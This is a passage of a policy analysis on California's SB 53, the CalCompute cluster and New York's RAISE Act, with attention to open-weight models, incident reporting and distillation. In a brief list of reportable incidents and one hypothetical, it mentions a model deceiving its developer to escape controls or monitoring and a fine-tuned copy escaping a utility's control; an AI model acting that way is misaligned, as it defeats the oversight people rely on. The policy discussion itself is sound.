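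The deadline starts only on "discovering" an incident, so the law doesn't require a developer to monitor downloaded copies, which resolves most of the objection. But the statute doesn't define discovery. If a newspaper reports that attackers used a fine-tuned version of a company's model, the company may have discovered the incident when it read the article, or only when it confirmed which model the attackers had used. The trade groups wanted more time to investigate, but the law instead lets a developer file an initial report and amend it later.

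Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents, and they apply unevenly to downloaded copies.

- *Unauthorized access, modification or theft of weights that causes death or injury.* An open license authorizes people to download and modify the weights, so this will seldom apply after release.
- *Harm from a catastrophic risk.* This can apply to a downloaded copy, for instance if someone uses it to make a biological weapon that injures more than 50 people.
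- *Loss of control that causes death or injury.* A single injury is enough. The law doesn't specify who must have lost control, so it could include a hospital running its own copy.
- *A model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring.* A developer has no monitoring on a stranger's computer, so this applies mainly before release and to copies the developer runs itself.

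It is also uncertain whether a heavily modified copy still counts as the original developer's model for this purpose. The duty covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models." A developer could argue that the modified copy is somebody else's model, and the Attorney General could reply that "pertaining to" is broad and that publishing the original materially contributed to the harm. In September, the trade groups asked legislators to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, but the law contains no such exclusion. A cautious developer will report the incident, since reporting takes little effort and isn't an admission of fault.

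A large developer can't ignore misuse altogether, because it must describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, and it must follow that framework. For an open-weight model, that might mean giving users an address for reporting problems, reading security research and searching public sites for dangerous fine-tunes. But the developer chooses the methods and could choose very modest ones.

Members of the public can report incidents directly to the Office of Emergency Services, as the expert group had suggested. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so it could miss the reports most likely to reveal misuse of downloaded copies.

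### Fine-tuning another company's model

SB 53 counts a model's training computation cumulatively, including both initial training and later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for further training, it has a frontier model and can't avoid the law by dividing the work into stages.

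Under the same rule, a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is itself a frontier model. Suppose a hospital group downloads the model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $50,000 fine-tuning it on medical records. The total compute is still above the threshold, and almost all of it comes from the original training.

The hospital group is nevertheless not a frontier developer. The definition, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* repeats, covers a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The hospital group used $50,000 worth. An argument that the computing power used in the model's earlier training also counts toward the group's total would probably fail. Everyone who fine-tuned a frontier model would then meet the condition automatically, and courts usually avoid readings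 that leave part of a statute, here the words about what the person "has used", with no effect.

The July text was much riskier for the hospital group. It defined a large developer as a person who had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counted the original training run toward that figure, and had no separate test of the person's own compute use. Only the revenue condition protected small companies. Read literally, the text could have made a hospital group, bank or retailer with more than $100 million in revenue a large developer for spending a few thousand dollars to fine-tune a downloaded model. The September text removed that risk for ordinary businesses that adapt open-weight models, which probably helped them more than the higher revenue threshold did.

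The new wording also leaves out companies that spend far more than the hospital group. If 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million, as estimated earlier, a company could download an open-weight frontier model, spend $100 million retraining it and publish the result without a transparency report. SB 1047 would have made that company a developer with its own duties once it had spent about $42 million, and would have held the original developer responsible for smaller changes. Under SB 53, the company has no duties, and the original developer at most has to report an incident it discovers.

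### Who supported and opposed the bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In a letter reprinted in the September analysis, it told legislators that the bill would formalize what it and other leading companies already did, and that without a law, competition might tempt them to cut back on safety work and disclosure. The law closely resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal for limited enforcement before harm occurs, but has no equivalent of the liability after a catastrophe that the company also wanted. Anthropic's letter doesn't mention open-weight models.

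Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Common Sense Media, the University of California and the state's labor federation were among the other registered supporters.

The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. In July, the Chamber of Progress criticized the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold," but the July text had no such threshold. Its objection to the burden of preparing for speculative misuse was stronger. Legislators later simplified the disclosures and limited the framework to companies with much higher revenue.

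The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. They acknowledged that the September text was an improvement but objected to the penalties and the lack of a period for correcting mistakes. They also argued that the law's coverage should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of a powerful model.

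The expert group had made the same point about revenue thresholds, which gave this criticism some authority. But it fits poorly with the groups' defense of open-source developers, because a law based only on risk would probably impose more duties on small companies that publish the weights of capable models. Legislators chose to wait, and their findings accept that smaller developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

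Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI Alliance all took part in the fight over SB 1047. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed none of them as a supporter or an opponent of SB 53. Their absence isn't an endorsement, and staff warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments, but it is consistent with how the two bills differ. SB 1047 could have stopped them from publishing weights, whereas SB 53 mostly requires large developers to provide documents that many already produce. The registered opponents that raised the problem of modified open models were general trade groups.

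### What the state must report from 2027

The public will see little of the incident reporting during the law's first year. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first summary until 1 January 2027. The summary will go to the governor and the legislature without naming companies. It partly restores SB 1047's plan to publish anonymized incident reports, which legislators removed in August 2024.

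The Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by the same date and every year afterward. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the deadlines. The department must consider the views of the open-source community, but it can't change a definition itself. In July, legislators had planned to let the Attorney General do so by regulation. Leaving changes to the legislature better protects open-weight developers from an official who wants to extend the law to smaller models, but they will have to wait for the legislature to change the 10^26 FLOP threshold if it comes to cover models that everyone considers harmless.

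## CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster

SB 53 also provides for the planning of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford large-scale computing. Users would send it jobs over the internet, as companies do with machines they rent from commercial cloud providers. SB 1047 included an earlier version, which Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face praised in the same letter that criticized much of the rest of the bill. But by early December 2026, the state had not funded CalCompute or appointed the body that was supposed to plan it.

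### From consultants to a consortium

The June 2024 text of SB 1047 required California's Department of Technology to hire consultants to create CalCompute. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the consultants' first objective was to study the safe deployment of large AI models. They also had to compare the main cloud companies' capacity and prices, find out what computing power the state could use in a natural disaster, and work out how to limit harm from the projects CalCompute supported. The department could add private donations and grants to any funding from the legislature. Wiener promised the committee that he would move the project into the state's university system.

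The August amendments, as reflected in the enrolled text that AGORA reproduces, replaced the consultants with a 14-member consortium in the Government Operations Agency. The consortium had to make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California and to submit its report by 1 January 2026. The report no longer had to cover harm from supported projects, which would have been relevant if a university had trained a powerful model on the cluster and published the weights.

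Newsom's veto ended this plan along with the rest of the bill. Wiener revived it in 2025 in SB 53, which at first covered only CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers. An early draft on LegiPlex repeats much of the vetoed wording and uses the same section number. CalCompute was probably one of the least controversial parts of either bill, since no senator voted against SB 53 until Wiener added the disclosure duties. It was also easy to support because it costs nothing until legislators vote again.

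### What the law sets up

SB 53 doesn't create the cluster. It provides for a consortium that would write a framework for creating it. It divides the consortium's 14 seats among four groups, according to the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection:

- **Four researchers** from the University of California, other academic institutions and national laboratories, appointed by the Secretary of Government Operations.
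- **Four experts** in technology and AI, also appointed by the Secretary.
- **Three labor representatives**, appointed by the Speaker of the Assembly.
- **Three public-interest representatives**, such as ethicists and consumer advocates, appointed by the Senate Rules Committee.

The law reserves no seat for open-source developers or startups, although SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models had one for the open-source community. *What the Consortium Does*, by the advocacy group UC CalCompute Coalition, lists open-source AI development among the skills the group would like the technical experts to have, but the Secretary doesn't have to follow that advice.

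The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027 and must cover seven subjects:

- the computing resources that already exist in California;
- the cost of CalCompute and possible sources of money;
- its governance;
- who may use it and for which projects;
- the state's technology workforce;
- any partnerships with companies or other outside bodies;
- the use of current public employees to build and run it.

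SB 53 also requires a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform," with staff to run it and train its users. That seems to rule out giving researchers vouchers for a commercial cloud, which would be quicker to arrange and wouldn't require the state to buy thousands of chips.

None of these provisions, including the January deadline, takes effect until the legislature appropriates money for them "in a budget act, or other measure," according to the bill summary on CalMatters. SB 53 therefore allows the legislature to fund the consortium through an ordinary bill, whereas SB 1047 would have required a budget act. The University of California may accept private donations if it hosts CalCompute, but a donation can't create the consortium.

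Even if fully funded, the consortium would produce only a report, and the law dissolves the consortium once the legislature receives the report. Legislators would then have to decide whether to build the cluster, which would require a second, far larger appropriation.

### The position in December 2026

The 2026–27 state budget was the first full chance to fund CalCompute. In April, the Department of Technology asked for one new position and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants to carry out its own duties under SB 53. Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026) includes that request and lists several proposals from the Government Operations Agency, but nothing for CalCompute. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that the state then left CalCompute out of its budget during a May review.

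The omission came as the state's finances were improving. The Spokesman-Review's *AI boom helps erase California’s multibillion-dollar budget deficit* reported that Newsom had raised his three-year revenue forecast by $16.5 billion, largely because of taxes on AI-related stock gains. His $349 billion plan still contained no significant new spending proposals, and analysts expected deficits to return. The final budget gave the University of California more than $500 million in additional ongoing support, according to CalMatters' *Newsom’s final budget sends more than a billion dollars* (2026). The university can use that money to hire faculty and cover rising costs, but this general support wouldn't activate the CalCompute provisions.

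Lack of money is a weak explanation for the missing consortium. Its members would be reimbursed for expenses but not paid, so a report would have cost the state very little. Legislators and the governor may have hesitated because a report would lead to requests for a much larger sum, but neither has publicly given that reason.

An independent group has since formed its own consortium. Daniel Romo, its director, told StateScoop that the group already had the necessary contacts and that the Government Operations Agency "gave us their blessing." The group was probably the UC CalCompute Coalition, which had been collecting nominations for the official seats. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities, along with Empire AI, New York's public computing initiative for researchers.

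It expects to publish a report by 1 January 2027 on which institutions have computing power, which need it and how they could share it. It also plans to study training programs for workers and to keep its map of resources up to date. This would cover some of the seven subjects in the law. But the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee didn't choose its members, and the legislature has no obligation to treat their work as the report it asked for. The Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports, showed no filing in August.

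CalCompute's best prospect of funding is a surcharge proposed in a report that the agency published on 16 November 2026. AI companies would pay the surcharge on the fees they owe to independent auditors, and the state would spend the proceeds on CalCompute. A four-person panel wrote the recommendations after Newsom asked for advice following cyberattacks by AI agents. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign.

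How much a surcharge would raise depends on fees that companies don't yet have to pay. If those fees came to $100 million a year, a 10% surcharge would raise $10 million, enough to rent about 570 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each. At that price, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $140 million, which the surcharge would take 14 years to raise.

### What a public cluster could train

Neither bill gave CalCompute a budget or a size. In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Coalition Research* listed the group's analysis of cost and funding as still in progress. Because there is no official figure, the table compares clusters of different sizes. It assumes, as before, that each H100 achieves 40% of its maximum speed, and that one project uses the whole cluster.

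| Task | Computation | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* | Under 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Under 18 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Spend $1 million of computing trying to make an open-weight model dangerous | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| Train a model like Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 years | Under 4 months |
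| Reach the bills' threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 9 to 10 months |

A cluster of 1,000 chips would take so long to train a frontier model that the model would be outdated well before training finished. A cluster of 10,000 could train something like Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, but only by shutting out every other user for months, which would be hard to justify at a public facility meant to broaden access. Newer chips would shorten these times, but the leading companies would have them too.

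Buying 10,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $300 million, not including buildings, networking, electricity or staff. That is more than half of the increase in the University of California's ongoing support for 2026–27. The chips for the smaller cluster would cost about $30 million, a more plausible amount for a state to spend on a new research program.

CalCompute would be much more useful for work on models that somebody else has trained. The first two rows of the table describe serious safety research. With 1,000 chips, a university group could repeat OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss on another company's open-weight model, or train its own small models to test a method such as data filtering. At 16 chips per copy, the cluster could also run about 60 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so nonprofits and public agencies could use open-weight models without buying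 access from an AI company.

California's researchers already have some alternatives to CalCompute. *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some colleges are building AI products to rival ChatGPT and that the University of California and the community colleges are discussing an expansion. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) explains that the San Diego Supercomputer Center, part of the University of California, leads the operations center for a federal program that gives researchers access to AI computing. These alternatives weaken the case for building CalCompute, though it would add capacity and could serve community groups that have no connection with a university.

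### CalCompute as a concession

In the letter Mozilla published, the three groups praised the CalCompute proposal for offering "computational resources necessary for building AI" and for fostering equitable innovation. CalCompute was already in the bill by then, so it wasn't a concession to their objections. It is better seen as a benefit that Wiener offered alongside the new duties.

CalCompute would mostly have benefited people who had no duties under SB 1047. A company large enough for the bill to cover would have had little use for a shared university cluster. The cluster's likely users, academics and small groups, mainly worried that large companies would stop publishing model weights. If that had happened, a public cluster of 1,000 chips could have helped researchers study older models but couldn't have trained a substitute for the next model a company withheld.

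Neither bill requires CalCompute's users to publish the models they train. The legislature left the conditions of use to the consortium, which could favor open-weight projects, treat them like any others, or restrict the release of models that might be dangerous. A rule that publicly funded models must normally have public weights would have given open-source groups a much more definite benefit.

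The proposed uses for CalCompute also compete with one another. The November report presents it as a way for independent researchers to test advanced systems and look for security risks. Romo supports that but told StateScoop it was "such a small aspect" of what communities need, and he wants wider access and more public control over the technology. Safety testing would benefit open-weight models in particular, because researchers who study them have to find their own computers to run them.

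### An unfunded promise in a crowded bill

Opponents of SB 1047 concentrated on its duties and penalties, but CalCompute deserves criticism too. Two successive bills provided for the cluster without funding it, and more than a year after Newsom signed the second, California had not paid for even the planning stage. Legislators could claim credit for supporting small developers while leaving the expense to a later budget. It would have been reckless to commit hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone had worked out who would use the cluster or how large it should be, but legislators could have funded the study to answer those questions.

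It was also a mistake to put CalCompute in the same bill as rules for frontier developers. The cluster doesn't depend on those rules, and some groups that disliked them supported it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he stopped both, and the deadline for the consortium's report moved back a year. Wiener could have carried CalCompute in a separate bill, as he briefly did with SB 53, when the bill's only other provisions were for whistleblowers. A separate bill would also have needed money and might have got no further, but legislators would have had to consider the project on its merits.

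CalCompute has some support outside the debate over AI safety. In *State Should Build Computing Center, Empower Staff to Use AI, Hoover Urges*, Noone reports that the Little Hoover Commission, which monitors California's government, recommended a state computing center. But Wiener, the project's main champion in Sacramento, was elected to Congress in November 2026. After the panel reported that month, Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and on authority to shut models down, but CalMatters reported no similar promise from him about CalCompute. The panel's recommendations again combine the cluster with controls on developers, including a requirement to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. If legislators put all the recommendations into one bill in 2027, open-source groups may again have to oppose a bill that would fund the cluster they want.

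## New York's RAISE Act: from a ban on unsafe release to disclosure

New York's legislature passed a release prohibition less than nine months after Newsom vetoed California's. Both houses approved the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, and IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* describes the Senate vote as nearly unanimous. The prohibition was then dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, who wanted a law closer to SB 53.

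### The text that passed

The June text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), put its duties on "large developers," meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training frontier models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, the same two figures as in SB 1047, or one distilled from such a model. Only the final training run counted toward the cost. The first draft, from March, counted all the computation "used in training a model," which could have included failed runs and experiments.

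Under the RAISE Act's release prohibition, a large developer had to hold back any frontier model whose deployment posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The definition of "deploy" included making a model available for others to modify and copy, so the rule covered publishing weights. It was therefore open to the same objection as in California, that it would in practice ban open release of the most capable models.

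Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. SB 1047 also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that people carried out with a model's help, and it set the damage threshold at $500 million. New York's prohibition was therefore much narrower on hacking, where developers of open-weight models would have had the most trouble defending a release.

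In other ways the bill was stricter than the enrolled SB 1047. SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging a developer's care, while New York's bill required "appropriate safeguards" without explaining what made a risk unreasonable. New York's Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one without showing that anyone had been harmed. SB 1047 had the same maximum penalties for a model that cost $100 million, but only in cases of actual harm, theft or an imminent threat. Under the New York bill, the Attorney General could also ask a court to block a release but could not seek damages, and private citizens could not sue.

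Accredited colleges and universities were exempt to the extent that they did academic research. Nonprofit laboratories had no such exemption, although few could have spent $100 million. A developer could pass its duties to a buyer by transferring all its intellectual property in a model. An open license would not have transferred those duties, because the developer keeps its own rights.

### Models distilled from a frontier model

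Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to reproduce them. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also record the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which gives the student much more to learn from than the selected token alone. Companies with closed models often hide those probabilities and forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. Open-weight teachers are therefore especially useful for distillation, and people use it to make models that run on a laptop or a single server.

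Under the June text, a student model counted as a frontier model if its teacher model had crossed the 10^26 FLOP and $100 million thresholds and the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The March draft had no minimum cost for the student, so one that cost a few hundred dollars would have counted.

The $5 million minimum excluded nearly everything that small groups do. At the earlier assumptions of $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter student model on about 8.5 trillion tokens. Training the same model on a billion tokens of a teacher model's answers would cost about $600.

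A developer that spent more than $5 million on a distilled model still had no duties unless it was also a large developer, which required spending more than $100 million in total. A startup's $6 million distilled model would have counted as a frontier model, but the startup would have needed about 17 of them to pass the $100 million threshold.

The distillation clause mainly affected companies that train a very large model and publish smaller versions of it. Suppose a company keeps a $300 million teacher model private and spends $10 million distilling it into a student model, whose weights it publishes. Training the student takes about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the main threshold, but the student may have much of the teacher's skill at biology. The clause applied the release prohibition to the student, which was a sensible way to cover cheap but capable models that a compute threshold misses.

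The drafting of the distillation clause was less sensible. It defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities," without saying how similar the capabilities had to be. A student model that matched its teacher in chemistry but trailed it everywhere else might not have been covered. A model distilled from a student might not have been covered either, because the clause required the teacher itself to have crossed the main thresholds.

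### Harm done by an intervening person

When someone other than the developer inflicted the harm, the June text attributed it to the developer only if three conditions held:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as "a probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

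Suppose someone downloads a published model, spends $50,000 removing its refusals and kills 200 people with a toxin that the model helped to design. The developer's contribution was substantial if the killer could not easily have done this without the model. The developer has a good argument on foreseeability, however. Anyone can predict that users will remove refusals, but mass murder is hardly a probable consequence of publishing a model, even if it is possible, so a court that applied the word "probable" strictly would have excused most releases.

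The third condition, about prevention, was less reassuring for open-weight developers. Filtering the training data is a different design, and a developer that skipped it could expect criticism. But the Attorney General could also have argued that keeping the weights private is a security measure. If a court had accepted that, every open release would have met this condition, and open-weight developers would have had to rely on the other two.

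### The AI Alliance's campaign

While Hochul considered the bill, the AI Alliance campaigned against it on a web page, calling it more onerous than any established framework in the world and a threat to open source in New York. Several of the page's claims don't match the bill's text.

The Alliance told readers that the bill covered developers who spend more than $5 million on a frontier model or a distilled one. It acknowledged in a footnote that the $5 million figure applied only to distilled models, but did not mention in either place that the developer must also have spent $100 million in total. A startup reading the page could easily have wrongly concluded that the bill covered it.

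The Alliance also said the bill had no exception for research and development or internal use, which was only partly true. The definition of "deploy" excluded training, developing and evaluating a model, so a laboratory could experiment without first publishing a protocol. But the definition did cover a company using its own unreleased model for other work, such as writing commercial software. The Alliance warned that company laboratories might move their research out of state to avoid the law. Moving would have achieved little if they still offered the finished model to New Yorkers, because the bill covered models deployed or operating in the state as well as those developed there.

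The Alliance objected that developers would have to monitor downstream use and report unauthorized access to released weights within 72 hours, which it called infeasible for open source. The bill didn't require monitoring. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred, and the incident had to show an increased risk of critical harm. Downloading weights under an open license also isn't unauthorized access. But reportable incidents included malicious use of the weights, and unlike SB 1047, the bill didn't limit the duty to copies the developer controlled. A developer that heard about misuse of someone else's copy would have had three days to investigate without being able to inspect the machine involved.

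The Alliance's complaint about distillation was also partly true but exaggerated. It said an open-source developer would have to assess and reduce every potential risk of any smaller model distilled from its own. Whoever trained the distilled model was responsible for those duties, but the original developer's protocol did have to include tests of whether someone could modify its model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Distilled models costing more than $5 million counted as frontier models.

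The Alliance's strongest argument was that "unreasonable risk" was subjective and that developers could be penalized for other people's acts that they "cannot predict or control." The rule on intervening people addresses much of the second point, since it depended on whether the developer could have foreseen and prevented the act. But the bill did nothing to make "unreasonable risk" less subjective. It neither defined the term nor listed considerations for judging it, and it allowed penalties before any harm occurred. A company deciding whether to publish weights therefore had less guidance in New York than the enrolled SB 1047 would have given it in California.

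Finally, the Alliance said that foreign developers would remain free to offer models in the United States. The bill made no distinction by nationality and exempted both Chinese and American companies that had spent less than $100 million. Removing that exemption would have brought more open-weight developers under the bill.

Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, defended the bill as ordinary product safety. "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" he asked on the Senate floor, according to Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. The comparison works well for a model on its developer's servers but less well for open weights, whose users can remove the safeguards. The $100 million test in the bill he wrote with Alex Bores, and its limits on developers' responsibility for harm caused by other people, were a better reply to the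 Alliance. Bores also had to defend the bill in private against the governor, who wanted a different one.

### The settlement

New York's governor has unusual leverage over a bill that the legislature has passed. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the governor has 10 days to act on a bill, or 30 when the legislature is out of session, but the state constitution sets no deadline for legislators to send it to her. The RAISE Act didn't reach Governor Hochul until December. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened either to replace the bill's whole text with California's law or to veto it. She and Bores settled on a compromise that used much of California's wording but kept several of New York's provisions.

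Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In her approval memo, she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). Legislators then passed the agreed changes as a chapter amendment, S8828, which she signed on 27 March 2026.

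The bill Governor Hochul signed in December was to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. The chapter amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027, but became law eight days after the bill was due to take effect. On the face of the two texts, New York's release prohibition was in force for about a week, though nobody appears to have tried to enforce it.

The table compares the June text with the amendment as New York State Senate (2026) prints it.

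| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models | Trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue over $500 million, counting affiliates |
| Other developers above 10^26 FLOP | No duties | Short transparency report and incident reports |
| Release prohibition | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
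| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in compute cost | No separate rule |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, and 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
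| Academic exemption | Any accredited college or university | Those in New York, and the Empire AI consortium |

The amendment removed less from the original bill than some law firms report. Cooley lists annual outside audits and whistleblower protections among the removed provisions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists the audits. The text that passed in June has neither, so both firms may have worked from an earlier draft.

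The main gain for open-weight developers was the end of the release prohibition, which left them in much the same position as under SB 53. Removing the distillation clause had a smaller effect. A company that trained a $10 million student model on the answers of its private $300 million teacher could publish the student without even a transparency report, because the amended law counts computation on the student and any model it was built from, but not on the teacher. Small open-source groups gained almost nothing, since the clause had hardly affected them. The public lost information about small models that large companies make from very powerful ones, and companies often release these small models openly.

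### The sentence that stayed in the memo

One sentence of Hochul's memo dealt directly with open-weight models. A developer's incident report on a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" could "describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's December account. Hochul mentioned this allowance alongside the changes she had agreed with the legislature, so open-weight developers had reason to expect it in the final law.

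The chapter amendment never mentions unaffiliated third parties or the limits of a developer's knowledge, though two of its provisions come close to addressing them. Section 1422 lets a developer file an amended report if it learns more after its first one. Section 1427 lets a large developer argue that another person was responsible for the harm, as the June text did.

The omission probably matters less than it seems. A report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the event involved internal use. A developer can say in that statement that it has never seen the modified copy. New York also copied California's good-faith exception to the ban on misleading statements, which should protect an honest admission of ignorance.

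Suppose a security researcher writes to a developer at nine on Monday morning to say that a utility's fine-tuned copy of the developer's model escaped the utility's control and injured a worker. If the researcher's evidence supports a reasonable belief that this happened, the developer must report it by nine on Thursday in New York, while California would allow 15 days. The developer has no logs and may not have the modified weights, but it can say so in the report, include what the researcher told it, and amend the report when the utility replies.

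Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) argued in January that the memo's sentence would not solve the timing problem, because a developer may get the facts wrong if it reports early or miss the deadline if it waits. The firm wanted protection for preliminary reports that later need correcting. The March amendment partly provides this through amended reports and the good-faith exception, but it doesn't explicitly exempt honest mistakes from penalties.

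The missing sentence would also have had a drawback for open-weight developers. It assumed that a developer might have to report on a copy that strangers had modified, which the statute leaves uncertain. The memo refers only to a report, "if any," but a prosecutor could still have cited the sentence as proof that the law required such reports. Without it, a developer can still argue that a heavily modified copy is no longer one of "its frontier models." New York courts sometimes consult a governor's memo when a law is unclear, so either side may yet quote this memo.

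The Department of Financial Services could settle the matter with a regulation under which a developer satisfies the law by reporting what it knows about a modified copy and explaining what it can't find out. The regulation could also exclude copies with more than a certain amount of fine-tuning, which would go beyond what Hochul promised.

### The new office

The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Unlike the California agencies that administer SB 53, it can write rules, and it may consider requiring further reports or publications. This power matters to open-weight developers because a rule could require them to report details of an incident that only the person running a copy of the model has.

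Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026. He is Marc Gilman, formerly general counsel of a compliance company, and the state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the law, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The law lets the department recover its costs from large frontier developers. If ten developers split the $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1 million.

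Registration opened on 10 November, through an online portal described in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, naming their owners and contacts, and renew every two years. A company that doesn't file a disclosure statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the office can fine it $1,000 a day. A company can meet this condition for releasing a model by filing paperwork, however dangerous the model is.

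The registration section could worry people who run downloaded models, because it imposes a daily fine if "any person" operates a "large frontier model" (a term the law never defines) in the state without a current disclosure. Read in isolation, this could cover a New York hospital running a model whose developer had failed to register. But the section refers to a disclosure "as required by this section," and only large frontier developers have to file one. A fine against the hospital would therefore probably fail, although a clarification in DIGIT's rules would be more reassuring.

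So far the department appears to have issued instructions instead of formal regulations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers must send summaries of risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If the first quarter covered is January to March 2027, the first summaries are due on 30 April. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

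Hochul has also opened a state testing center at Binghamton University, which will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. For open-weight models that includes the weights, so the center's researchers can test them far more thoroughly than closed models, though only after release.

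New York may still change the law. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill that would make the office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk," as Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) summarizes it. The bill was still in committee at its last recorded action. Large developers must follow their own frameworks, so a standard requiring them to rule out unreasonably dangerous releases would restore much of the June prohibition. Hochul said in September that the state could require a "kill switch." Unless legislators limit that requirement to copies a developer controls, it will revive the argument over SB 1047's first shutdown clause.

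### Federal preemption

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. As of early December 2026, Congress had not done so for frontier AI. SB 53 remained in force, and the RAISE Act was still due to take effect in January 2027.

The Trump administration has also tried other ways to curb state AI laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, it told the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge those laws, and it threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered onerous. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as already preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both actions and reports the response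 of Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. The lawsuits the outlet describes targeted Colorado, which rewrote its AI law before any court ruled.

A lawsuit against New York would need a better basis than the order itself. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested in 2025 that the government might call the disclosure rules compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts, or argue that New York was in effect regulating AI companies nationwide. The chapter amendment weakens both arguments a little, because it makes companies describe their own methods without prescribing their conclusions and applies only to models with some connection to New York. The territorial limit is weakest for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes weights can't keep them out of the state.

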